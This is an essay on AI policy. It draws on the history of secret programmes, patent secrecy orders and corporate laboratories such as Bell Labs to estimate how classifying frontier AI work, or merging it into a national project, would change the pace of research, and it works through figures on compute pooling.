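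The government had told the public that the launches were part of a scientific programme called Discoverer, so few people knew how badly the real project was going, and few could demand its cancellation. The same secrecy would have kept a hopeless project alive. But officials wanted CORONA's pictures even more after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, and the engineers knew after each launch what had gone wrong. Alignment researchers seldom get a result as clear as a failed launch, so they would find it harder than those engineers did to learn from failure while working in secret.

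All of these projects built a specific machine for one customer, who could tell whether it worked. They were more like a project to train a particular model than like open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which outsider has the idea they need.

### Discoveries that stayed secret

In public-key cryptography, each person has a pair of linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt, so two strangers can write to each other securely without first agreeing on a secret.

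James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised in 1970 that people could exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ kept its discovery secret until 1997 and made little use of it. The calculations were slow on 1970s computers, and an agency with couriers and a fixed list of correspondents could distribute its keys by hand.

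The published version reached banks, software companies and later online shops, which needed to deal securely with customers they had never met. Public-key methods now protect most of the web. Publication also let mathematicians everywhere try to break the methods, which gave users good reason to trust those that survived. GCHQ made the discovery first but lacked the users who would have found these applications. Its secrecy delayed the technology by only a few years, because outside researchers were already working on the same problem.

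In other cases a secret lead lasted much longer. Differential cryptanalysis is a way to break a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studying how the differences spread. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed in the 1970s for general use, resisted the attack surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the standard's designers, explained that this was because IBM had known about the technique by 1974, at least 16 years before Biham and Shamir published it. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, which already knew about the technique.

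This secrecy hurt outside researchers. During the 1980s, engineers at a Japanese telephone company designed a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very weak against differential cryptanalysis. Many academics also suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in the American encryption standard, since IBM would not explain some of its design choices. They were wrong about this, but nobody outside could check.

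The lead lasted so long partly because very few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, while the NSA employed many mathematicians. Frontier AI is more like public-key cryptography, where outsiders caught up within a few years. Thousands of researchers in several countries work on closely related problems, so outsiders would probably rediscover most classified methods fairly soon. Rediscovery would reduce both the damage secrecy does to progress elsewhere and the lead it can protect.

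### What patent secrecy did to other inventors

The best evidence on outsiders comes from the US Patent Office. In July 1940 Congress allowed it to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors had no right of appeal, and later amendments made violations punishable by up to two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the roughly 11,200 orders issued during the war, which covered about one application in 25. In the peak year for radar, they covered 61 per cent of applications in that field. While an order lasted, the inventor could not disclose the invention or patent it, though he could offer it to the government and might be paid later. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

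Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so a direct comparison between secret patents and others would be misleading. Secret patents received more than one and a half times as many later citations as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross therefore compares secret patents by application date. An inventor who applied in 1940 might have to keep quiet for five years, and one who applied in 1945 for only a few months. If long secrecy discourages later inventors, the early secret patents should receive fewer citations than the late ones, relative to ordinary patents from the same field and year.

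Among inventors who were not working on government war research, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive at least one later citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. Thousands of other applications that officials considered for secrecy but let go show no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The gap is concentrated in citations from inventions made three or four years later, and then it fades. Inventors did not permanently forget the secret work, but they lost a generation of improvements to it.

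Gross finds no significant difference in the full set of patents, which includes those of war contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may have allowed the work to continue. Reporting the 15 per cent without this qualification overstates the result.

Secrecy also affected what companies did next. Gross took companies that had received at least one secrecy order and compared their patenting before and after the war with the share of their wartime applications that the government had made secret.

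| Outcome | All patent holders | Without war research contracts | War contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of patenting in the affected field, 1946–50 | 27 points lower | 40 points lower | No significant change |
| The same, 1951–55 | 30 points lower | 38 points lower | No significant change |
| The same, 1956–60 | 25 points lower | 26 points lower | No significant change |
| Chance of any later citation, 1945 secret patents against 1940 ones | No significant difference | Nearly 15 per cent higher | No significant difference |

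The first three rows compare a company whose applications in a field had all been made secret with one that had almost none made secret. The effect lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. Small companies reacted most. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts that this explains the whole effect, because large companies can switch from patents to trade secrets more easily, and they changed least. A small company that has moved its engineers to another field may find it too expensive to move them back.

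Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The orders seem to have achieved their purpose. Until 1945, new words from secret patents were no more common in print than new words from other patents. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped, both in patents and in the millions of books that Google has scanned. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. But this only tests whether the public learned about an invention. A determined spy has other sources, and Fuchs and Hall were passing on secrets in the same years.

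The study can't show how much invention the country lost overall. The most affected fields were growing quickly both before and after the war, which suggests the total damage was limited, but no good comparison group exists to confirm this.

### When scientists lost touch with the frontier

The First World War separated scientists for longer and more completely. After 1914, researchers in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany and its allies. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war the Allies boycotted German scientists until 1926, according to the summary on VoxEU. Germany mattered a great deal because its scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

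*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85 per cent, relative to citations of work from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's older papers about as much as before, which suggests that they did not know about the newer ones, rather than that they refused to cite them out of spite.

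The study then compares fields within the same country. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from the other side, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output in top journals fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. The result holds after adjusting for how much the war disrupted each country and each field. It also holds when chemists are excluded, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

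The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. In absolute terms, productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as less productive ones. For AI, this suggests that the number of papers a government would suppress matters less than whether they include the few that everyone else builds on.

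### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

The historical studies compare secrecy with openness, but frontier companies are not open today. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, and leading companies have since kept many of their best techniques secret. Classification would replace commercial secrecy with a stronger kind, so outsiders should lose less from this change than either study implies.

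Classification would still be a real loss to research, because commercial secrets leak. Researchers take unwritten know-how with them when they change jobs, and products reveal what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with comparable results on many tests and described how it was trained. Classified work would leak less, especially if the government also withheld the models. Denying such lessons to Chinese companies is one of the main purposes of classification, but American start-ups and universities would lose them too.

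The First World War also differs from classification in that it stopped scientists from reading other people's work, while classification stops cleared researchers from publishing their own. Cleared researchers could still read everything that remained public. The harm to them would come later, because outsiders would no longer know where the frontier was and would produce less work worth reading.

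Suppose, for illustration, that outside knowledge matters as much to a frontier lab as German research did to American biochemists, so that losing all of it would cut output by 30 per cent. Suppose also that commercial secrecy has already removed half of it. Output is then 85 per cent of what full openness would allow, and losing the rest would reduce it to 70 per cent, or 0.82 times the current pace. Since cleared researchers could keep reading public work, the true figure for the first few years is probably much closer to one, perhaps 0.95.

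A merger might bring some gain, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide methods from one another and a single national project could let their researchers compare notes. Gross found no significant harm to war contractors, who could share secrets with permission, and companies inside a national project would be in a similar position. Small firms without a government contract would be more like the inventors who left their fields, and a rule classifying frontier work would give them a reason to leave even before they received an order.

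Internal compartments could still slow research. The companies' existing secrecy is mostly aimed at competitors, and many of their researchers can still discuss problems across teams, so strict need-to-know rules would be a large change. The rules would also have to cover the AI agents that now do part of the research, since an agent that can search all of a company's code and results is as much of a risk as a person who can. If Szilard's figure of 0.7 is a reasonable lower limit for a heavily compartmentalised project, compartments could easily slow research more than the loss of outside ideas would. A project with Oppenheimer's rules might lose very little speed, apart from the time spent on clearances and the loss of foreign staff who could not get them.

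Officials would find those rules hard to accept. A spy at Los Alamos could steal a bomb design, but his government still had to build plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium. Stolen model weights can be used without such plants, and an important training method may fit on a page. The companies could restrict access to the weights without limiting what researchers discuss, because few researchers need to copy the files. Protecting the methods is harder because the people who most need to discuss them could also leak them.

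## What made Bell Labs and other corporate laboratories productive?

Companies develop frontier AI today in corporate laboratories, the research organisations they fund, so government control would change an existing laboratory rather than create a new institution. The usual model of a good corporate laboratory is Bell Labs, which belonged to AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone network. Its researchers invented the transistor (1947), information theory, which is the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry (1948), the solar cell (1954) and the Unix operating system (1969).

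### Who paid for Bell Labs

In 1950 Bell Labs had 6,000 employees. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1 per cent of the US total, according to Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues' *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017). By 1981 Bell Labs had more than 24,000 employees, and Time magazine put its annual budget at $1.6 billion.

Most people at Bell Labs designed equipment for the telephone system. Noll (2015), who worked there as an engineer in the 1960s, estimates in *Memories* that only about 6 per cent of the staff belonged to the research department. Research of all kinds took about 12 per cent of the budget, which was roughly 0.3 per cent of AT&T's revenue.

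AT&T could easily afford this because it was a regulated monopoly. Its local telephone companies paid it up to 2.5 per cent of their revenue each year for technical and administrative services, and AT&T spent about 30 per cent of that money on research. In a 1985 report, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called the fee a "tax" on telephone calls. The local companies could not opt out, and they passed the cost on to their customers, who had no other telephone company to choose. Researchers therefore had steady funding for years at a time and did not have to apply for grants.

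Bell Labs researchers also worked close to the engineers. The telephone network raised hard problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and AT&T made such a wide range of equipment that it could use results from many fields. Bell Labs kept some control over a product after the factory started making it, which was unusual. Staff published about 2,000 papers a year, which helped attract good scientists. These explanations come mainly from former employees and officials, and nobody can test them separately, because Bell Labs had all these advantages at once.

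The monopoly also made AT&T slow to turn inventions into products. Bell Labs engineers proposed cellular telephones in 1947, but Americans could not buy commercial service until 1983, partly because regulators took decades to release the radio frequencies. In the 1930s, federal investigators found that AT&T used fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it controlled. Once customers could choose their own office switchboards, AT&T's share of that market fell from 100 to 24 per cent in eight years. Its small digital switchboards cost about 75 per cent more to make than the cheapest competitor's.

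A single national AI project would resemble Bell Labs in having assured funding and no domestic rival. That would suit research that takes a long time to produce results, including some alignment research. Being slow to turn research into products would matter less, because it would mainly delay releases rather than new capabilities.

### How AT&T ran a nuclear weapons laboratory

Bell Labs was evidently able to run classified military projects alongside a research department that published freely. It took on about a thousand military projects in the Second World War, and later worked on anti-aircraft missiles, sonar and the radar line across the Arctic. In March 1955, according to its own project history (Bell Laboratories, 1975), the Army asked it for an 18-month study of defence against future air threats, including long-range missiles. The work lasted two decades and led to Safeguard,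 a system Bell Labs designed to shoot down nuclear missiles. The National Security Archive lists Bell Labs among the insiders who expressed doubts about the system. Defence work brought in 30 per cent of Bell Labs' income in 1971 and 2 per cent by 1976.

AT&T also managed Sandia, a secret laboratory in New Mexico that turned bomb designs into usable weapons and engineered the systems that kept them safe. Sandia began as a division of Los Alamos. In 1946 and 1947, officials from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, visited the weapons laboratories and discovered that the stockpile of ready bombs they had expected did not exist. They wanted a manager with factory experience, and the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, wanted to give up weapons engineering in peacetime. In May 1949, four months after his Justice Department had sued to break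 up AT&T, President Truman asked the company to take over Sandia.

The contract divided the work in a way that a government could copy for AI. Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, describes its terms:

- The government owned the buildings and equipment, paid every bill, set the security rules and decided what happened to inventions.
- AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up a subsidiary with $1,000 of capital to employ the staff and run the laboratory.
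- AT&T supplied managers and experts when Sandia needed them. Only 14 of the 1,742 people there in November 1949 came from AT&T's companies, rising to about 70 by 1953.
- AT&T took no fee or profit, and the government covered its liability for accidents, even negligent ones.

AT&T's president insisted on working without a fee because he did not want the company to appear to profit from weapons. The commission's General James McCormack would have preferred to pay one so that he could penalise AT&T for its blunders. AT&T's negotiator still refused a fee and asked for freedom in return. The contract required "good industrial practice" instead of setting detailed rules on costs, so the company could organise the work much as it organised its own. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor* confirms that the laboratory was a deliberate copy of Bell Labs.

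AT&T ran Sandia until October 1993. It gave little explanation for leaving, but the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab* reported that the company was worried about liability, because the Department of Energy had begun pressing contractors to accept responsibility for accidents and pollution. The next contractor, Martin Marietta, did want a fee, which Physics Today put at $10.3 million for the first year.

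Contractors can ignore many government rules on purchasing and pay, so this model could protect an AI laboratory's speed better than direct state management. The evidence is limited, though. Furman writes that Sandia thrived under AT&T, but she was writing an official history for Sandia, and there is no similar laboratory under civil service management to compare it with.

AI companies would also be in a more awkward position than AT&T was. AT&T did not sell bombs, so it could hand over the inventions and take no profit without harming its main business. Until 1983 the contract stopped it from profiting on sales to Sandia, apart from communications equipment. An AI company's government work and commercial products would depend on the same models and methods, so it would have to either give up control of its most valuable inventions or persuade the government to let it sell what it had learned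 at public expense.

An AI company doing dangerous work for the state would probably also ask for the protection from liability that AT&T received. This protection was reasonable for nuclear weapons, since no private company could have paid for a major accident, but it removes much of a contractor's financial reason to be careful. Officials would then have to rely on inspections, or on a fee they could withhold when safety work was poor.

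### What happened when others could use Bell's patents

The government's dependence on AT&T made the company harder to regulate. The Justice Department's 1949 suit aimed to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. In 1952 AT&T, with the Pentagon's support, got the case frozen by arguing that its help was needed in the Korean War. The defence secretary later told the attorney general that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The case ended in January 1956 with a settlement that let AT&T keep Western Electric. An AI company that becomes essential to national security could expect similar protection from other regulators, including any responsible for safety.

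The settlement did require AT&T to stay out of other industries and to license its existing patents to almost anyone for free. This opened up 7,820 patents at once, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. Watzinger and colleagues used the change to measure how much those patents had held back other inventors. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by field, year and number of earlier citations. If free licensing helped other inventors, the Bell patents should have been cited more than the matched patents after the settlement.

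The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. Citations of the Bell patents rose in 1955, after AT&T offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 per cent more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, and about 6 per cent among large, old companies.

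None of the gain came in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. AT&T's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a competitor with free access to the patents had almost nobody to sell to. In the journal version of their paper, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) likewise found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting independent chip makers "really get started".

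These patents were already public, and AT&T had been licensing them for 1 to 6 per cent of sales. Removing a modest fee and the need to negotiate was enough to produce the 17 per cent increase. Classification hides the invention, so it could hinder outsiders more than Bell's patents did. But free access to AI methods would help start-ups much less if a few companies, or the state, controlled the compute needed to use them.

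### What the 1984 breakup changed

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and the Pentagon again pressed for a settlement. This time AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies, which became independent on 1 January 1984. Many people feared the breakup would ruin Bell Labs.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than they otherwise would have (plausible range 7 to 31 per cent). Bell's successor companies filed about 24 per cent fewer patents, but produced as many top patents as before. Inventors also tried a wider range of technical approaches. Research spending in the industry rose too, so the increase in patents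 probably wasn't only due to companies filing them more readily.

Merging the American AI companies would be roughly the reverse of the AT&T breakup. If the merger cut output by the same factor that the breakup raised it, the pace multiplier would be 1/1.19, or about 0.84. This estimate is rough at best, because much of the gain came from companies that AT&T had kept off its network, and few newcomers can afford to build frontier AI under any arrangement. The study also counts patents across an industry, whereas a capability timeline depends on how fast the leading developer moves.

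Patents are also a poor measure of basic research. In *Bell system R&D activities*, Noll (1987) found no major change in staff or funding in the first years after the breakup, though he warned that competition might make Bell Labs more secretive. But the breakup had ended the fee that paid for long-term work, so AT&T had to fund research from businesses that faced competition. In 1996 it spun off most of Bell Labs as part of a new equipment company, Lucent. In Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks*, Brinkman, speaking for the laboratory, acknowledged that it had fewer physicists than before. In 2008 Alcatel-Lucent, which then owned Bell Labs, ended its basic physics research.

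Other companies were making similar choices. The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that publications by American companies' scientists declined between 1980 and 2006 in a range of industries. Investors also came to value a company's scientific research less, while they valued its patents as much as before. So the breakup probably hastened a decline in basic research that would have happened at Bell Labs anyway.

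### Inventions that other companies used

One reason for this decline is that one company can pay for an invention and another can profit from it. Xerox, which made photocopiers, opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. By 1973 its researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and developed Ethernet, a way of linking computers in an office. Xerox never sold the Alto as an ordinary commercial product. In 1981 it released a related machine, the Star, but each workstation cost more than $16,000. Apple staff had visited PARC in 1979, and in 1984 Apple released the Macintosh, which used similar ideas and cost $2,495.

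PARC had some commercial success with the laser printer, which earned Xerox billions of dollars. The printer fitted easily into Xerox's photocopier business, while a personal computer needed different customers, prices and salespeople. Bell Labs rarely had this problem with telephone equipment, because its parent company was also the main customer.

Google had a similar experience with the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Eight of its researchers published the design in 2017. A transformer learns which words in a passage are relevant to one another and processes them all in parallel, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. Google used transformers in translation and search, but OpenAI built its GPT models on the same design and released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google had a comparable public product. By the end of 2023 all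 eight had left Google, several to start AI companies.

Publication almost certainly made AI as a whole advance faster, but it reduced Google's lead. In early 2023 Google reportedly told its AI researchers to delay papers until the company had used the work in products. This fits a broader finding by Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer, based on about 800,000 corporate publications, that companies do more scientific research when their own inventions draw on it and less when their rivals' inventions do. Rivalry among AI companies therefore speeds up work on the next product but discourages research that everyone could use. Such research often includes alignment methods, though a company also gains from them when they make its own models more reliable.

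### How today's AI companies compare

| | Mission laboratories | Classified programmes | Corporate laboratories | Frontier AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Large public budget until the goal is met | Public budget with little outside scrutiny | Company revenue | Investors, customers and cloud companies |
| Goal | One defined product | A weapon, aircraft or intelligence method for one customer | Better products, plus research that may help later | Products that sell now, and AGI |
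| Openness | Secret in wartime, more open for Apollo and vaccines | Cleared people only | Many papers and patents, some trade secrets | Public products, mostly secret methods |
| Rivalry | Usually a foreign power, sometimes parallel teams at home | Foreign militaries and spy agencies | Almost none for Bell Labs, strong for most others | Intense, at home and with China |
| Staff freedom | Fixed goal, fairly free choice of method | Wide in small teams, narrow under strict compartments | Wide in research departments, less in development | Wide choice of method, limited by compute and release dates |
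| Typical success | Atomic bomb, Moon landing | U-2 spy plane | Transistor, laser printer | Fast gains in model ability |
| Typical failure | Nuclear-powered aircraft | GCHQ's unused encryption method | Another company profits from the invention | Possibly neglect of research that pays off late |

Today's AI companies have far more capital than Bell Labs ever had. AT&T spent about $2.1 billion on research and development in 1982, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. The cloud companies planned to spend about 40 times as much on infrastructure in 2025, although much of that money pays for computers that serve customers rather than researchers.

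AI companies have much shorter time horizons than AT&T did. AT&T expected its equipment to last 20 to 40 years, so it made sense to study materials and methods that might take a decade to produce useful results. An AI company's best model can fall behind a competitor's within months. A researcher who wants a large share of the company's compute for a five-year project has to compete with colleagues who are preparing the next release.

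Government control could lengthen those horizons without merging the companies. Congress could charge every frontier developer a fee, modelled on what AT&T's local companies paid, and spend it on long-term alignment research. No company would fall behind its American rivals by contributing, because all would pay. At 0.3 per cent of revenue, the share that Bell's research cost, a company with $50 billion in annual sales would contribute $150 million a year.

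## How much would pooling the country's AI compute speed progress?

A research fee would leave each company with its own computers, while a consortium or a single national project would combine them. Pooling compute is the most concrete reason to expect government control to speed up AI, and its effect is the easiest to estimate because analysts can count chips.

### The 2025 estimate

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and electricity behind AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much compute a national project could gather by the end of 2027. In their scenario, the government starts a project that takes over private compute and costs as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assume political support and examine only whether there would be enough chips and power.

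The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year, which was about $122 billion at the size of the 2025 economy. NASA's budget peaked at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume a project that spends the larger sum every year for three years, with 80 per cent going to hardware. In 2025 a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, bought about 22 billion operations per second, and they expect that to improve by 30 per cent a year. If all the chips train one model for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles the speed, the training run uses 1.2e29 operations, or FLOP (12 followed by 28 zeros).

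In their other method, Berg and Ho extrapolate Nvidia's sales to American customers, without considering the state's budget. They estimate that the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3e29 FLOP. Under the first method's assumptions, that many chips would produce closer to 1.8e29 FLOP, so the two methods' results are closer than they appear from the published figures. Berg and Ho settle on 2e29 FLOP, about 500 times the compute used to train the largest model at the time, and estimate that a run of this size would be roughly two years ahead of trend.

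Very little of those two years comes from new money. The $244 billion a year is almost the same as the $230 billion that Berg and Ho already expected American companies to spend on hardware annually. The gain comes from putting the chips under one management and using them for one model. They estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about a year of progress. If compute grows fourfold a year, a two-year lead requires 16 times as much, so the remaining factor of three or four would have to come from devoting a much larger share of the chips to a single run. If state money came on top of private spending and doubled the total, it would add half a year.

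### Converting chips into time

If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and pooling multiplies it once by *k*, the project moves ahead by ln *k* / ln *g* years. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). With *k* = 4.5 and *g* = 4, the gain is 1.50/1.39, or roughly 1.1 years. With fivefold growth, it is 0.9 years.

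Newer data suggest a smaller multiple. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.62 million. Together they used 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. These are rough estimates, and Google's true figure could be as high as 2.5 million. In that case Google would be the largest user, and pooling would multiply its compute by only 2.8.

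| What the project pools | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Gain if compute grows 4x a year | Gain if compute grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2.6 | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |
| All five laboratories | 3.5 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Berg and Ho's consolidation | 4.5 | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Everything the five largest cloud companies own | About 8 | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

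The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that took all of it would also take the computers that run other companies' software and Instagram's recommendations, and some of the computers are abroad.

The last column is included because growth has slowed. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Pooling saves more time when growth is slower, because a company on its own would take longer to reach the same amount of compute.

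### Why the gain comes only once

Pooling the companies' chips gives a project a one-time jump in compute but doesn't make its compute grow faster afterwards. Once the chips are merged, the pool grows only as fast as factories make chips and builders finish data centres.

Suppose a capability needs 64 times the compute the leading company has today. If the company's compute grows fourfold each year, it reaches that level in three years. A pool that starts 3.5 times as large and grows at the same rate reaches it in 2.1 years. If the capability needs 4,096 times as much compute, pooling shortens the wait from six years to 5.1. Pooling saves 0.9 years in both cases, but it multiplies the average pace by 1.43 in the first and 1.18 in the second. Forecasters should therefore subtract a fixed number of months for pooling, and use a multiplier for lasting effects such as compartmentalisation.

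The gain could also shrink over time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so OpenAI's share grew. A merged project would start with a large share and have less room to increase it. If its compute tripled each year, while OpenAI's would otherwise have kept quadrupling, the project would reach a capability two years away 0.6 years sooner, and one four years away about a month sooner. This estimate is pessimistic, since a merged project could also outbid other users for a while. But companies are already pooling some compute themselves. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from SpaceX.

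Models also improve because researchers find better methods, so a year's growth in compute accounts for less than a year's progress. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A year's fourfold growth in compute then has the effect of twelvefold growth, and pooling 3.5 times the compute gains only half a year of progress. That estimate is slightly too low, because a larger pool could also run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. But experiments also need good ideas, and pooling chips doesn't add researchers. A reasonable estimate is therefore that pooling the five laboratories would gain six to ten months if nothing goes wrong.

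### How much could the state still add?

Companies now spend much more on AI than the $244 billion a year that looked like a huge national effort in 2025. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment inside the United States at $581 billion for the year, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. That is more than twice Apollo's peak share of the economy and over four times the Manhattan Project's. Press reports often give larger totals, but these include projects abroad and spending unrelated to AI. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five companies planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026.

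The companies are also on course to pass Berg and Ho's chip forecast without a national project. The world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continues and the five largest cloud companies keep their 71 per cent share, they will own about 37 million by the end of 2026. Berg and Ho expected the whole country to have 27 million by the end of 2027.

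A programme that took the same share of the economy as Apollo did would now cost about $260 billion a year. Added to private spending, it would increase American AI investment by about 45 per cent. Even if all the money were spent on chips at today's prices, and the programme ran long enough to increase the whole stock of chips by the same proportion, the gain would be only about three months of progress.

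Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, will cost $58 billion when complete and hold the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s. At that price, a single project could buy the equivalent of about 8 million H100s with the same $260 billion, which is more than all five laboratories had at the end of 2025. But the laboratories' compute is still growing. At fourfold growth, they would have about 24 million by the end of 2026, before the government could build much.

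Much of the money would also go on higher prices. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes the head of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, as saying the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Its prices for older Nvidia chips rose by 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Memory makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and a July 2026 Federal Reserve note also identifies it as a constraint. When memory factories are already at full capacity, a rich new buyer mostly takes chips from other buyers. A priority order under the Defense Production Act would do the same, but the government wouldn't have to outbid anyone. The government could pay for new factories, but these take years to build. A war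 over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, might persuade Congress to fund a national project just as the supply of chips collapsed.

### Is there enough electricity?

Berg and Ho calculate that their 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average consumption. They think a government could supply this power by giving the project priority on equipment and using part of the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that energy companies already planned to add in 2027.

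Their power estimate is probably much too low. They scale the power down because training uses only 40 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, but a chip running at 40 per cent still draws most of its full power. Epoch AI later estimated Colossus 2's power at 1,531 MW for the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s. At that rate, 27 million would need about 23 GW.

No single site comes close to either number. The largest AI data centre in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1 GW for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest under construction, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 GW in 2028. The five largest planned sites total 9.1 GW. A national project would have to spread a run of this size over many distant sites and synchronise the chips over long links. The companies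 also use different chips, mainly from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and software written for one type needs work before it runs well on another.

These limits matter much less for pooling than for new construction. Chips already running have electricity, so a merged project could start using them without waiting for a grid connection. Mixed chips are also less of a problem for experiments, since each experiment can stay on one type. If the government wants faster progress within a year or two, its authority to reallocate compute is therefore more useful than its budget.

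### Does the fall in AI shares change the answer?

Private funding looked less secure by the autumn of 2026. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. Four of the five large investors that Quiroz-Gutierrez examined spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. The Decoder, citing Epoch AI, reported that big technology companies' infrastructure spending was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations grew by 23 per cent. They can only continue this by borrowing or selling shares. An analyst quoted by Thoelcke now expects $3 trillion to $4 trillion of data centre spending by 2030, down from $7 trillion.

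This probably changes little for 2027, because customers have already reserved most of the capacity. An August case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI also concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on the company's compute, although that was before the worst of the sell-off.

After 2027 the state could matter more. Goldman Sachs forecast in August that American AI investment would rise from 1.8 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 2.5 per cent in 2027. If investors refused to pay for that increase, a programme on the scale of Apollo could replace all of it. That would keep AI on its previous path, which is better than a slump, but it would not bring AI sooner than people expected before investors pulled back. Investment has stopped suddenly before. Slok (2026) points out in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that American spending on telecoms networks peaked at 1.2 per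 cent of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed. A forecast that credits a national project with rescuing investment should therefore include the probability that investment will need rescuing.

### Who pays when the models are not for sale?

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If every laboratory in a pool kept that same split, the pool's research compute would still be 3.5 times OpenAI's. If the pool stopped serving customers and used every chip for research, it would have seven times OpenAI's research compute, and the gain would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years.

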